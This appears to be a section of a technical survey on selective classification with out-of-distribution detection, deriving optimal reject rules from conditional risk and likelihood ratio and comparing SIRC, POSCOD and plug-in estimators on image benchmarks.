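Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs among everything the system receives, so that a share $1-\pi$ is ID. The input $x$ has density $p_I(x)$ under the ID distribution and $p_O(x)$ under the OOD distribution. Each outcome has a cost:

| | System answers | System rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ID input | 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right | $\varepsilon_1$ |
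| OOD input | $\varepsilon_2$ | $\varepsilon_3$ |

Franc and colleagues allow other losses for ID inputs, such as the size of the error when the labels are numbers. They assume $\varepsilon_2$ is greater than $\varepsilon_3$, so rejecting an OOD input is always better than answering it.

The *conditional risk* $r(x)$ is the classifier's expected loss on an input $x$ if $x$ is ID. With the costs above, this is the probability of a wrong answer. The *likelihood ratio* is $g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x)$.

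The total expected cost is a sum over inputs, so the designers can minimise it for each input separately. For a given $x$, the two choices contribute

$$\text{answer:}\quad \pi\, p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2 + (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x)$$

$$\text{reject:}\quad \pi\, p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3 + (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1$$

The system should answer when the first amount is smaller. Subtracting $\pi\, p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3$ from both and dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ gives the rule: accept $x$ when

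$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < \varepsilon_1$$

By Bayes' rule, $\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)$ is the odds that the input is OOD. The second term is therefore these odds times the extra cost of answering an OOD input. If the two sides are equal, answering and rejecting have the same expected cost.

The classifier appears only in $r(x)$, so replacing it doesn't change $g(x)$. Franc and colleagues show that the best system uses the classifier with the lowest possible risk on every input, but the rejection rule can be derived for any fixed classifier.

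With no OOD inputs, $\pi$ is zero and the system accepts an input whenever $r(x)$ is below $\varepsilon_1$. This is *Chow's rule* (1970). If instead the classifier never makes a mistake on ID inputs, $r(x)$ is zero and the decision depends only on the likelihood ratio. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form and also obtains error detection and OOD detection as special cases.

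Narasimhan and colleagues also show why softmax confidence cannot replace both terms. A classifier trained only on dogs and cats divides all its probability between those two classes. Suppose one input has a 45% chance of being a dog, 45% of being a cat and 10% of being something else, while another has chances of 5%, 5% and 90%. An ideal classifier gives dog and cat 50% each for both inputs, so the maximum softmax probability is the same. They prove that for some distributions no softmax threshold produces the optimal decisions.

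### Four inputs

Suppose 10% of inputs are OOD, rejecting an ID input costs 0.2, answering an OOD input costs 1, and rejecting an OOD input costs nothing. The weight on $g(x)$ is then $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, and the system accepts inputs that score below 0.2. The four inputs in this table are invented.

| Input | Conditional risk $r$ | Likelihood ratio $g$ | Second term | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
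| A | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | accept |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.31 | reject |
| C | 0.02 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.58 | reject |
| D | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | reject |

B is almost certainly ID, but the classifier is likely to misclassify it. C looks easy to classify but is five times as probable under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution.

Neither of D's terms exceeds 0.2, so a system that ran an error detector and an OOD detector separately, each with a limit of 0.2, would accept it. But D has a 9% chance of being OOD, and if it is ID, the classifier has a 15% chance of being wrong. Answering therefore costs 0.23 on average, while rejecting costs 0.18.

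The decisions also depend on how common OOD inputs are. The system should accept D if fewer than about 5% of inputs are OOD, and C if fewer than about 3.5% are. It should reject even A once the OOD share passes about 26%. A fixed threshold can therefore become wrong when the OOD share changes, even if the classifier and both distributions stay the same.

### Limits in place of costs

Designers may find it hard to choose the costs because, as Franc and colleagues point out, a classifier's loss and the cost of a rejection often come in different units. A hospital would have to express a misdiagnosis and ten minutes of a doctor's time on one scale. They therefore offer two other versions of the problem, in which designers set limits on the detector and minimise the *selective risk*, which is the classifier's error rate on the ID inputs that the detector accepts.

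In the *bounded TPR-FPR* version, the detector must accept at least a given share of ID inputs and at most a given share of OOD inputs. The *bounded precision-recall* version keeps the first limit but replaces the second with a minimum share of accepted inputs that must be ID. Precision here is measured over accepted inputs, not over rejected inputs as in rejection precision.

Both versions lead to a score of the same form,

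$$s(x) = r(x) + \mu\, g(x)$$

with a weight $\mu$ and a threshold $\lambda$ that depend on the limits. To see why, let $a(x)$ be 1 if the detector accepts $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. Hold the share of accepted ID inputs fixed, so that minimising the selective risk means minimising the number of accepted ID errors. Then charge a price $\mu$ for accepting OOD inputs and give a credit $\lambda$ for accepting ID inputs. The amount to minimise is

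$$\int p_I(x)\,\big[\,r(x) + \mu\, g(x) - \lambda\,\big]\,a(x)\,dx$$

which is smallest when the detector accepts exactly those inputs for which the bracket is negative. The right prices are the ones at which the detector meets the limits.

Franc and colleagues prove the result by exchanging inputs. They treat each input as a point with coordinates $g(x)$ and $r(x)$. If the detector accepted one point and rejected another that was better on both coordinates, accepting more of the better point and less of the worse one would reduce errors without breaking a limit. A similar argument with three points shows that a straight line must separate the accepted inputs from the rejected ones. Inputs exactly on the line may need a random decision, but they almost never occur with continuous data.

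The precision-recall version reduces to the other one. If the detector accepts a share $\phi$ of ID inputs and at least a share $\kappa$ of all accepted inputs must be ID, its false acceptance rate can be at most

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\kappa)}{\pi\,\kappa}\,\phi$$

The designers must know $\pi$ to set this limit. They don't need it in the TPR-FPR version, because the fraction of ID inputs accepted and the fraction of OOD inputs accepted don't depend on how common each type of input is.

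### A test with known distributions

To compare scores without estimating anything, Franc and colleagues made up a problem in which each input is a single number. The ID data have three classes, whose overlapping bell curves are centred on −1, 1 and 3. The OOD inputs make up a quarter of the total and cluster tightly around 3, the centre of the third class. These distributions imply that the best possible classifier gets about 20% of ID inputs wrong if it answers all of them.

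The detector had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The last column gives the area under the OSCR curve, which shows accuracy on accepted ID inputs at each false acceptance rate.

| Score | Selective risk | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio alone | 0.157 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Fixed mixture, $r + 0.2\,g$ | 0.143 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Conditional risk alone | could not meet the limits | 0.76 | 0.86 |
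| Both scores, weight chosen for the limits | 0.133 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The OOD inputs lie where the classifier makes few mistakes on ID data, so a detector based on conditional risk has to accept most of them to accept 70% of ID inputs. A detector based on the likelihood ratio avoids accepting them, but it does not single out the inputs that fall between two classes, so it leaves more errors among the accepted ID inputs.

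The fixed mixture combines both terms but still does worse than the last score, so the weight matters as well as the form. Replacing the limit on false acceptances with a required precision of 0.9 slightly lowers the selective risk of the two-score method, to 0.129. This requirement is a little less strict, since by the formula above it allows a false acceptance rate of 23% instead of 20%.

The two standard measures, AUROC and OSCR, rank the single scores in opposite orders. The likelihood ratio has the best AUROC and the worst OSCR, and conditional risk has the reverse. Franc and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the selective risk at stated limits, which accounts for both kinds of mistake. This requires someone to choose the limits, but a working system requires that anyway.

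### Small differences on real images

Nobody knows $r(x)$ or $g(x)$ for real images, so Franc and colleagues substituted existing scores. They used the maximum softmax probability for the conditional risk, and either KNN or ViM, the scores with the best AUROC in their tests, for the likelihood ratio. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 as ID data, each with three OOD datasets, and required every detector to accept 80% of ID images.

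With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the selective risk was 0.676% for softmax, 0.665% for KNN and 0.652% for the two together. Adding softmax to ViM lowered its risk from 1.232% to 0.676%, the same as softmax alone. KNN with softmax matched the better of the two methods on AUROC (0.896) and OSCR (0.977).

The advantage in selective risk is only 0.013 percentage points, or about one image among those accepted from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The evaluation also favours combinations, because it uses the same examples to choose the weight and measure the risk. On those examples, a combination that can give either part zero weight cannot do worse than either part alone.

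The limit on false acceptances had little effect either. Franc and colleagues set it to the highest rate among the detectors, so every detector could meet it. As a result, the selective risks are almost identical for all three OOD datasets, and the comparison mostly measures how well each score detects classification errors on CIFAR-10. The real-image results are compatible with the theory but barely test the trade-off it describes.

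The table has exceptions to their statement that their combinations beat the other methods on every measure. With FashionMNIST as OOD data for MNIST, ReAct reached an AUROC of 0.985, while the two combinations reached 0.962 and 0.976.

### Learning the likelihood ratio from unlabelled inputs

The follow-up by Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), *SCOD*, short for selective classification with OOD data, is a stronger test. It gives the two kinds of mistake explicit weights. The system must accept at least a share $t$ of ID inputs and, within that limit, minimise

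$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{selective risk} + \alpha\cdot\text{false acceptance rate}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the relative cost of accepting OOD inputs. The best score is again a weighted sum, and now the weight has a formula:

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\, t}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)$$

Franc and colleagues count the absence of $\pi$ as an advantage, since in practice the share of OOD inputs is unknown and changes over time. However, designers who care about total cost still have to consider that share when they choose $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$, the weight on $g(x)$ is 0.9, eight times the weight in the four-input example. With the same costs for OOD inputs, the original rule would give that weight if about 47% of inputs were OOD. At this weight, B ranks as less suspicious than A.

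The paper also proves that no method that learns only from ID data can guarantee a nearly optimal detector for every possible OOD distribution, unless it has just one detector to choose from. The same training images are compatible with OOD distributions that require opposite decisions, and more such images would not reveal which distribution is the real one. A method can still work for particular OOD distributions if its assumptions about them are right.

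Their own method, POSCOD, therefore uses a second set of data, an unlabelled collection of inputs that the system has received in use. This collection mixes ID and OOD inputs. If it contains an OOD share $\rho$, its density is $m(x) = \rho\, p_O(x) + (1-\rho)\,p_I(x)$, so

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{m(x)}{p_I(x)} - (1-\rho)\right)$$

POSCOD trains a small model on the classifier's features to tell the ID training data from the mixture, and uses its output to estimate $m(x)/p_I(x)$. This ratio cannot fall below $1-\rho$, because the mixture always contains some ID data. An ordinary two-class model's estimate can fall to zero, so Franc and colleagues add a lower bound and learn it from the data. The learned bound also gives an estimate of $\rho$. They estimate conditional risk as one minus the maximum softmax probability.

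They tested the method with an ImageNet ResNet-50 and five OOD datasets. The table gives the quantity they minimise, in percent, averaged over all values of $t$ with $\alpha = 0.5$, so lower is better. SIRC is an earlier formula that combines the same two scores nonlinearly.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
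| POSCOD likelihood ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| Both, combined by SIRC | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Both, combined by the weighted sum | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The weighted sum's figure is about half that of softmax, or lower, on every set. The likelihood ratio alone is worse than softmax on four of the five sets, so its contribution is easy to miss when each score is tested separately.

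Much of this improvement comes from the additional data. When Franc and colleagues combined softmax with existing detectors that need no OOD examples, the best weighted sum scored 17.4 on SSB-hard, hardly better than softmax alone, and SIRC did slightly better at 17.0. The rule is optimal only when its two inputs are good estimates of $r(x)$ and $g(x)$, and ordinary OOD scores are poor estimates of $g(x)$.

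The test also favoured POSCOD because the unlabelled mixture contained images from the same OOD dataset as the test images. Shafaei and colleagues found that a detector trained on one set of outliers often fails on another, and the ImageNet experiment does not rule out the same problem for POSCOD. A system that keeps collecting its own recent inputs would have a similar advantage as long as new OOD inputs resemble those already collected.

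SIRC's disadvantage also comes partly from its parameter settings. With a likelihood ratio learned from pure OOD examples and both formulas tuned on the test data, the weighted sum scored 5.9 and SIRC 6.6 on SSB-hard, and SIRC was very slightly ahead on NINCO. Designers can't tune on test data, so they benefit from being able to calculate the weighted sum's weight in advance, but its linear form accounts for less of the difference than it appears from the table.

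### When the answer to an OOD input is right

The original rule applies a penalty of $\varepsilon_2$ to every OOD input the system answers, even if the answer is right. Franc and colleagues give all OOD inputs a special label that the classifier cannot predict, so in their notation even "dog" is a wrong answer for an OOD cartoon of a dog. The likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so the rule rejects any input that is unfamiliar enough, however accurate the classifier is on such inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues and the 2024 follow-up also use a fixed penalty.

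A fixed penalty for accepting an out-of-distribution input suits new classes, where every answer is wrong, but not covariate shift, where the classifier can still be right. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) distinguish these cases and measure the error rate over all the inputs a system accepts, whichever distribution they come from. Like Guérin and colleagues, they argue that designers who want reliable answers should directly reject the inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

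The rule of Franc and colleagues needs only a small change to follow this advice. The extension below is not from their papers. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gets $x$ wrong if $x$ is OOD, and let every rejection cost the same amount $c$, as it would if a person had to handle each rejected input. The probability that $x$ is OOD is

$$q(x) = \frac{\pi\, p_O(x)}{\pi\, p_O(x) + (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)}$$

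If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing, the expected cost of answering is the overall probability of error, and the system should accept $x$ when

$$\big(1-q(x)\big)\,r(x) + q(x)\,e(x) < c$$

Dividing by $1-q(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x) + \big(e(x) - c\big)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < c$$

This is the original rule with $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_3$ both equal to $c$ and the fixed penalty $\varepsilon_2$ replaced by the classifier's error rate $e(x)$. If the classifier is always wrong on OOD inputs, $e(x)$ is 1 and the penalty is fixed again.

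The next table applies this to the same four inputs, with a rejection cost of 0.2. It compares a classifier that always fails on this kind of OOD input with one that fails on 5% of such inputs. Both have the same conditional risk on ID inputs.

| Input | Chance of being OOD | Expected error, classifier always fails on OOD | Expected error, classifier fails on 5% of OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.07, accept | 0.02, accept |
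| B | 1% | 0.31, reject | 0.30, reject |
| C | 36% | 0.37, reject | 0.03, accept |
| D | 9% | 0.23, reject | 0.14, accept |

The decision on C depends on the classifier, even though C's likelihood ratio is 5 with both classifiers. The system should accept C if the classifier gets fewer than about 52% of such OOD inputs wrong. The decision on D also depends on the classifier, but B is rejected with either one because it is hard to classify even if it is ID.

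A classifier always fails on inputs from new classes, so $e(x)$ cannot be lower than the share of such inputs among the OOD inputs that resemble $x$. Suppose the second classifier also fails on 5% of the covariate-shifted inputs that resemble C. If about half or more of the OOD inputs that resemble C belong to new classes, the system should still reject C.

When $e(x)$ is smaller than $c$, the second term is negative, so a higher likelihood ratio favours accepting the input. In this case, the classifier is more reliable on OOD inputs than the rejection cost requires, so there is no reason to reject an input just because it is probably OOD.

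The invented example with 1,000 inputs shows the same reversal for a whole group. The original classifier gets 80 of the 200 covariate-shifted inputs wrong. Rejecting all 300 OOD inputs costs 60 for the rejections and 35 for the remaining errors, 95 in total. Rejecting only the 100 inputs from new classes costs 20 for the rejections and 115 for the errors, 135 in total. The better classifier gets only 20 of the shifted inputs wrong, so rejecting only the new-class inputs now costs 75, while rejecting all OOD inputs still costs 95.

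### One ratio for right and wrong answers

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, reach a similar result without separating ID from OOD inputs. They use the density $p_c(x)$ of inputs that the classifier gets right and the density $p_w(x)$ of those it gets wrong. Both densities cover every input the system may receive. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a detector that accepts inputs with a high ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ accepts the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers rejected. They note that earlier rules combining ID and OOD terms mostly assume semantic shift and need adapting for covariate shift.

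Their ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the extended rule. If $w$ is the classifier's overall error rate, Bayes' rule turns "the probability of error is below $c$" into

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} > \frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{1-c}{c}$$

Both densities are specific to one classifier, so replacing the classifier changes the ranking. One form requires examples of right and wrong answers from the full mix of inputs, while the other requires separate estimates for ID and OOD inputs.

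If every input has exactly one correct label and the detector has complete information, the probability of error is either 0 or 1. The rule then accepts exactly the inputs that the classifier labels correctly, which Guérin and colleagues call the model scope. A real detector has only scores or features, which many inputs share, so its probabilities are averages over similar inputs. Because of this averaging, the rule can also reject the lucky guesses that Anthony and colleagues worry about. When ink hides the lesion and the classifier guesses between two diagnoses, its probability of error is 0.5, so with a rejection cost of 0.2 the system rejects all such images, including those the classifier would have guessed correctly.

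The likelihood ratio $g(x)$ can still be useful under covariate shift, which strictly means that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. An input is then equally likely to be misclassified whether it came from the ID or the OOD distribution, so averaging over the two gives $e(x) = r(x)$, and the rule reduces to Chow's rule, which doesn't use $g(x)$. But designers have to estimate $r(x)$ from training data, and the estimate may be badly wrong where such data are rare. A high $g(x)$ is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable, even though it doesn't change the true risk.

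The extended rule therefore has one additional requirement, an estimate of how often the classifier fails on OOD inputs. Unlabelled inputs of the kind POSCOD uses can show that unfamiliar images are arriving, but not whether the classifier gets them right, so someone has to label a sample. A small sample may be enough when the error rate is far from the break-even point. On 20 labelled inputs like C that are known to be OOD, a classifier that fails on 5% would make about one error, and one at the break-even rate of 52% would make about ten.

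## Scores that combine unfamiliarity with likely error

The rule that minimises expected cost depends on the classifier's conditional risk and the likelihood ratio, neither of which anyone can observe for a real image. Two methods replace them with computable scores. SIRC multiplies the classifier's doubt about its answer by a factor that grows when the input's features look unfamiliar. The plug-in estimators keep the optimal rule's weighted sum and substitute an estimate for each unknown. Both are meant to avoid a weakness of ordinary OOD scores, which can get better at detecting OOD inputs while getting worse at catching the classifier's errors.

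### How a better OOD score can miss more errors

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that a new score can beat an old one at OOD detection in two ways. It can rate OOD inputs as more suspicious, or it can rate ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong as less suspicious. Both raise the AUROC, because OOD detection counts every ID input as one that the detector should accept.

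The second effect can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier gets 81% of ID inputs right. A score separates these correctly classified inputs from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.95, and gives misclassified ID inputs the same distribution of values as OOD inputs. Its AUROC for OOD detection is $0.81 \times 0.95 + 0.19 \times 0.5 \approx 0.86$. Now suppose a second score differs only in giving misclassified inputs the same distribution as correctly classified ones. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 0.95, although it separates correctly classified inputs from OOD inputs no better than the first score does. Its AUROC for separating correctly classified from misclassified ID inputs is 0.5, which is chance, compared with 0.95 for the first score.

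Xia and Bouganis found that most of the energy score's apparent advantage over the maximum softmax probability came from accepting more of the classifier's errors on in-distribution (ID) images. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, and it misclassified 19% of the test images. Energy was better than softmax at separating iNaturalist images from ID images as a whole. They then set both thresholds to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images. Energy accepted 32% of the iNaturalist images and softmax 33%, but energy accepted 70% of the misclassified ID images, against 52% for softmax.

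### Multiplying two scores

SIRC, short for softmax information retaining combination, starts with a primary score $S_1$ that is good at finding errors. This can be the maximum softmax probability or the negative entropy of the softmax probabilities. The secondary score $S_2$ comes from the features and should be lower for OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis tried the sum of the features' absolute values, called the feature norm, and the *residual*, which measures how much of the feature list lies outside the main directions of the training features. They reverse the sign of the residual so that lower values are more suspicious. The combined confidence is

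$$C(x) = -\big(S_1^{\max} - S_1(x)\big)\Big(1 + e^{-b\,(S_2(x)-a)}\Big)$$

where $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest value that $S_1$ can take, which is 1 for the maximum softmax probability.

The constants $a$ and $b$ need no OOD examples. Engineers compute $S_2$ for a set of ID images, take its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and set $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which an input's $S_2$ exceeds the ID mean, the formula with softmax confidence becomes

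$$-C(x) = \big(1-\mathrm{MSP}(x)\big)\big(1+e^{-(z+3)}\big)$$

and the system rejects an input when this value is too high. The table works through four invented inputs, with a rejection threshold of 0.2.

| Input | Softmax confidence | $z$ | Doubt, $1-\mathrm{MSP}$ | Factor | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | accept |
| F | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.42 | reject |
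| G | 0.95 | −5 | 0.05 | 8.39 | 0.42 | reject |
| H | 0.999 | −5 | 0.001 | 8.39 | 0.01 | accept |

E and G have the same softmax confidence, but G's features are far outside the usual range, so SIRC multiplies the classifier's uncertainty about G by more than eight. F is hard to classify but looks ordinary, so SIRC treats it almost exactly as softmax would.

The factor barely changes the ranking of likely errors because it hardly varies among ordinary ID inputs. Within one standard deviation of the mean, it ranges only from 1.02 to 1.14, so two such inputs can swap places only if their doubt values differ by less than about 11%.

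H shows the drawback of multiplying. If $\hat r$ stands for the doubt and $u$ for $e^{-(z+3)}$, the product is $\hat r + \hat r u$, so SIRC gives unfamiliarity less weight when the classifier is more confident. The optimal rule has the form $r + \mu g$, where the weight $\mu$ doesn't depend on the input. SIRC would reject G at any $z$ below about −4.1, but H only below about −8.3. An input from a new class that the classifier confidently mistakes for a known one can therefore pass unless its features are extremely unusual.

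### What SIRC gained on ImageNet-200

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on nine OOD sets, using three network designs and training each design five times. The table gives results for ResNet-50 with every threshold set to accept 95% of the classifier's right answers. Near-ImageNet-200 contains classes similar to the known ones, the colonoscopy images are frames from medical videos, and the noise images are random pixels.

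| Score | ID errors accepted | OOD accepted, average of nine sets | Near-ImageNet-200 | Colonoscopy | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52% | 43% | 60% | 27% | 57% |
| Softmax entropy | 54% | 38% | 58% | 18% | 52% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% | 69% | 14% | 29% |
| GradNorm | 88% | 44% | 87% | 43% | 13% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% | 80% | 45% | 0.3% |
| SIRC, softmax probability and residual | 52% | 35% | 60% | 27% | 11% |
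| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54% | 30% | 59% | 18% | 5% |

When SIRC combined the maximum softmax probability with the residual, it accepted 8 percentage points fewer OOD images on average than the maximum softmax probability alone, and no more ID errors. The version that combined entropy with the residual accepted 13 points fewer than the same baseline, but switching to entropy alone accounted for 5 of those points.

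The residual is a poor detector by itself. Its AUROC for separating out-of-distribution inputs from correctly classified ones averaged 0.58, and on the colonoscopy images it was 0.38, worse than guessing. SIRC's performance barely dropped on those images because the residual made them look more familiar than usual, which keeps the factor close to 1. ViM simply adds the same residual to the energy score, and it accepted 45% of the colonoscopy images, compared with 14% for energy alone.

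Plain softmax does as well as SIRC on Near-ImageNet-200, which involves distinctions like that between a cricket and a grasshopper. On iNaturalist, it also does as well as SIRC with the residual.

The alternatives beat softmax in use only if OOD inputs are common enough. A rough calculation from the published ResNet-50 rates assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad and that the OOD inputs are an even mix of the nine sets. Under these assumptions, energy lets through fewer wrong answers than softmax only if more than about 30% of inputs are OOD. The threshold is about 49% for ViM and under 3% for SIRC with entropy and the residual. Xia and Bouganis saw the same pattern when they varied the mixture. Softmax was best when ID errors made up most of the total penalty, and the other scores caught up as OOD inputs became more common or were penalized more heavily. On the four OOD sets most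 like ImageNet, energy and ViM never caught up.

### Several secondary scores

No secondary score helped on every OOD set. In the journal version, Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, therefore use several at once. Each secondary score $S_m$ contributes its own factor, with constants set from ID data as before:

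$$C(x) = -\big(S_1^{\max}-S_1(x)\big)\prod_{m=2}^{M}\Big(1+e^{-b_m(S_m(x)-a_m)}\Big)$$

An input then needs to look unusual on only one of the scores for its uncertainty to increase. With entropy as the primary score, adding the residual had no effect on the colonoscopy images, but adding the distance to nearby training images (KNN) lowered the share accepted from 18% to 15%. On iNaturalist, adding the feature norm lowered the share from 28% to 25%, while the residual again had no effect. Adding all three scores to entropy improved on entropy alone more consistently than adding any one of them, and on some datasets the improvement was larger than with the best single addition.

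Each extra factor also disturbs the ranking of ID inputs a little, so this version, SIRC+, catches slightly fewer ID errors. Xia and Bouganis consider the loss small compared with the gain on OOD inputs. They acknowledge that SIRC was never meant to improve on softmax at finding ID errors. On Near-ImageNet-200, entropy accepted 58% of the images, and combining it with any one of the secondary scores gave 58% or 59%.

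### Estimating the two terms of the optimal rule

Narasimhan and colleagues object that a product of two scores does not have the form of the optimal rule, so SIRC can be suboptimal even if both scores are perfect. They illustrate the danger of relying on confidence with an example in which the data form four round clusters, one of which is missing from the training data. The classifier is more confident about the missing class than about the three it was trained on. SIRC shrinks the penalty for unfamiliarity when confidence is high, as it is here, but a weighted sum does not.

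Their method asks designers for two numbers: the largest share of inputs that the system may reject, and a cost $c$ between 0 and 1 for accepting OOD inputs, with $1-c$ as the cost of ID errors. The system rejects an input when

$$(1-c)\,\hat r(x) + (c-\lambda\pi)\,\hat g(x) > \lambda(1-\pi)$$

Here $\hat r(x)$ is one minus the maximum softmax probability, $\hat g(x)$ is an estimate of the likelihood ratio, and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD. $\lambda$ acts as a penalty for each rejection, and designers adjust it until the system rejects the permitted share of inputs. Since $\lambda$ also affects the weight on $\hat g$, changing the permitted share can change how the detector ranks two inputs, whereas SIRC keeps the same ranking at every threshold.

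In the version that uses only ID data, designers take an existing OOD score and treat it as an estimate of $1/g(x)$. Narasimhan and colleagues used the feature norm and the residual, as Xia and Bouganis had done. They prove a bound on how much this can cost compared with the best possible classifier and rejection rule:

$$\text{extra cost} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y \big|p(y\mid x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\big| + \big|q(x)-\hat q(x)\big|\Big]$$

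The average is over an equal mix of ID and OOD inputs. Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $y$ for an ID input, $q(x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ drawn from that mix is ID, and hats mark the estimates.

The bound guarantees nearly optimal decisions when the estimates are accurate, but it guarantees little when they are rough. If both terms average only 0.05, the extra loss could still be 0.4, when the total loss cannot exceed 1. Designers cannot calculate the bound for their own system, because the ID data don't show how far a feature norm is from the true likelihood ratio.

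### Using inputs the system has received

The other version adds an unlabelled collection of inputs received in use, in which ID and OOD inputs are mixed. It estimates the likelihood ratio in four steps:

1. Train a network with the usual class outputs and one extra output, $s(x)$, which learns to distinguish the ID training data from the mixture.
2. Use $e^{-s(x)}$ as an estimate of the mixture's density divided by the ID density.
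3. Average $e^{-s(x)}$ over some inputs that are certainly ID. If the OOD density is zero there, this average estimates the ID share of the mixture, $\omega$.
4. Calculate $\hat g(x) = \big(e^{-s(x)}-\omega\big)/(1-\omega)$.

Franc and colleagues use the same conversion in POSCOD, but don't need a set of inputs that are certain to be ID. Narasimhan and colleagues used a random 5% of the ID test images as theirs. Random ID images may resemble some OOD inputs, particularly under mild covariate shift, and then the estimated ID share is too high. The formula in step 4 then gives a $\hat g$ that is too low for inputs more typical of the ID data and too high for those more typical of the OOD data.

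For this version, Narasimhan and colleagues also bound the errors in the estimates. The bound shrinks with the square root of the gap between the training loss and the lowest loss any network could reach. The proof assumes that the OOD examples used in training come from the same distribution as those the system will face later. If the class outputs and the extra output share features, training also changes the classifier. Engineers who want to keep a finished classifier unchanged would need to fit the extra output to its frozen features, as POSCOD does.

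### Results for the plug-in estimators

The first experiments used a ResNet-56 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Half of the test inputs were OOD, and $c$ was 0.75, so accepting an OOD input carried three times the penalty of accepting an ID error. The table gives the average penalty for accepted answers over all rejection rates, so lower values are better.

| Score | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | LSUN, resized | Textures |
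|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.344 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.383 | 0.311 |
| Plug-in, ID data only, with residual | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.264 |
| Plug-in, trained with a mixture | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.187 | 0.249 |

Both plug-in versions beat softmax on all five sets. When both used the same residual, the ID-only version also beat SIRC every time, and on SVHN the gap was much larger than the variation between training runs.

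The mixture in this experiment was 90% OOD, but its OOD images came from a general collection of 300,000 web images. In another experiment, only 10% of the mixture was OOD, but those images came from the same source as the test images. The average cost then fell to between 0.199 and 0.221 on four of the five sets, but rose from 0.187 to 0.215 on the resized LSUN images. A small share of relevant OOD examples therefore usually helped more than a large share of unrelated ones, though on SVHN the version without any OOD examples still did better.

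The ID-only version was less dependable on ImageNet, where Narasimhan and colleagues tested it with BiT ResNet-101, a large pretrained network, and eight OOD sets. With the residual, the plug-in rule had the lowest cost on five sets but did worse than plain softmax on the other three, for example 0.252 against 0.220 on textures. With the feature norm, it did worse than softmax on all eight, for example 0.337 against 0.241 on CelebA, a set of face photographs. SIRC used the same feature norm, and its cost never differed from softmax's by more than 0.012.

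In theory, the weighted sum is better, but only when its second term is close to a likelihood ratio. The sum gives full weight to a score that is on the wrong scale or ranks OOD inputs as more familiar than ID ones, while SIRC rescales the score and gives it little weight for familiar-looking inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the plug-in rule often performs worse than SIRC when the ratio is badly estimated. Franc and colleagues found the same on SSB-hard when they used existing OOD scores. SIRC would therefore be safer for a team that has only ID data and cannot check its OOD score, but a team that can collect recent inputs has good reason to try the weighted sum.

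When OOD inputs are rare, the choice of score hardly matters. With 1% OOD inputs in the CIFAR-100 test, softmax had an average cost of 0.063 to 0.065, and SIRC and all the plug-in versions came within 0.003 of it. With 75%, the cost on SVHN was 0.488 for softmax and 0.378 for the ID-only rule with the residual. The difference also depends on the cost setting $c$. On SVHN with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the same rule lowered the cost by 0.024 when $c$ was 0.5 and by 0.149 when it was 0.9.

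### Two thresholds

In a more recent proposal, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), Li and colleagues keep the OOD score and the confidence score separate and set a threshold for each. The system answers only if an input passes both. Their measure, DS-F1, is the highest F1 score over all pairs of thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

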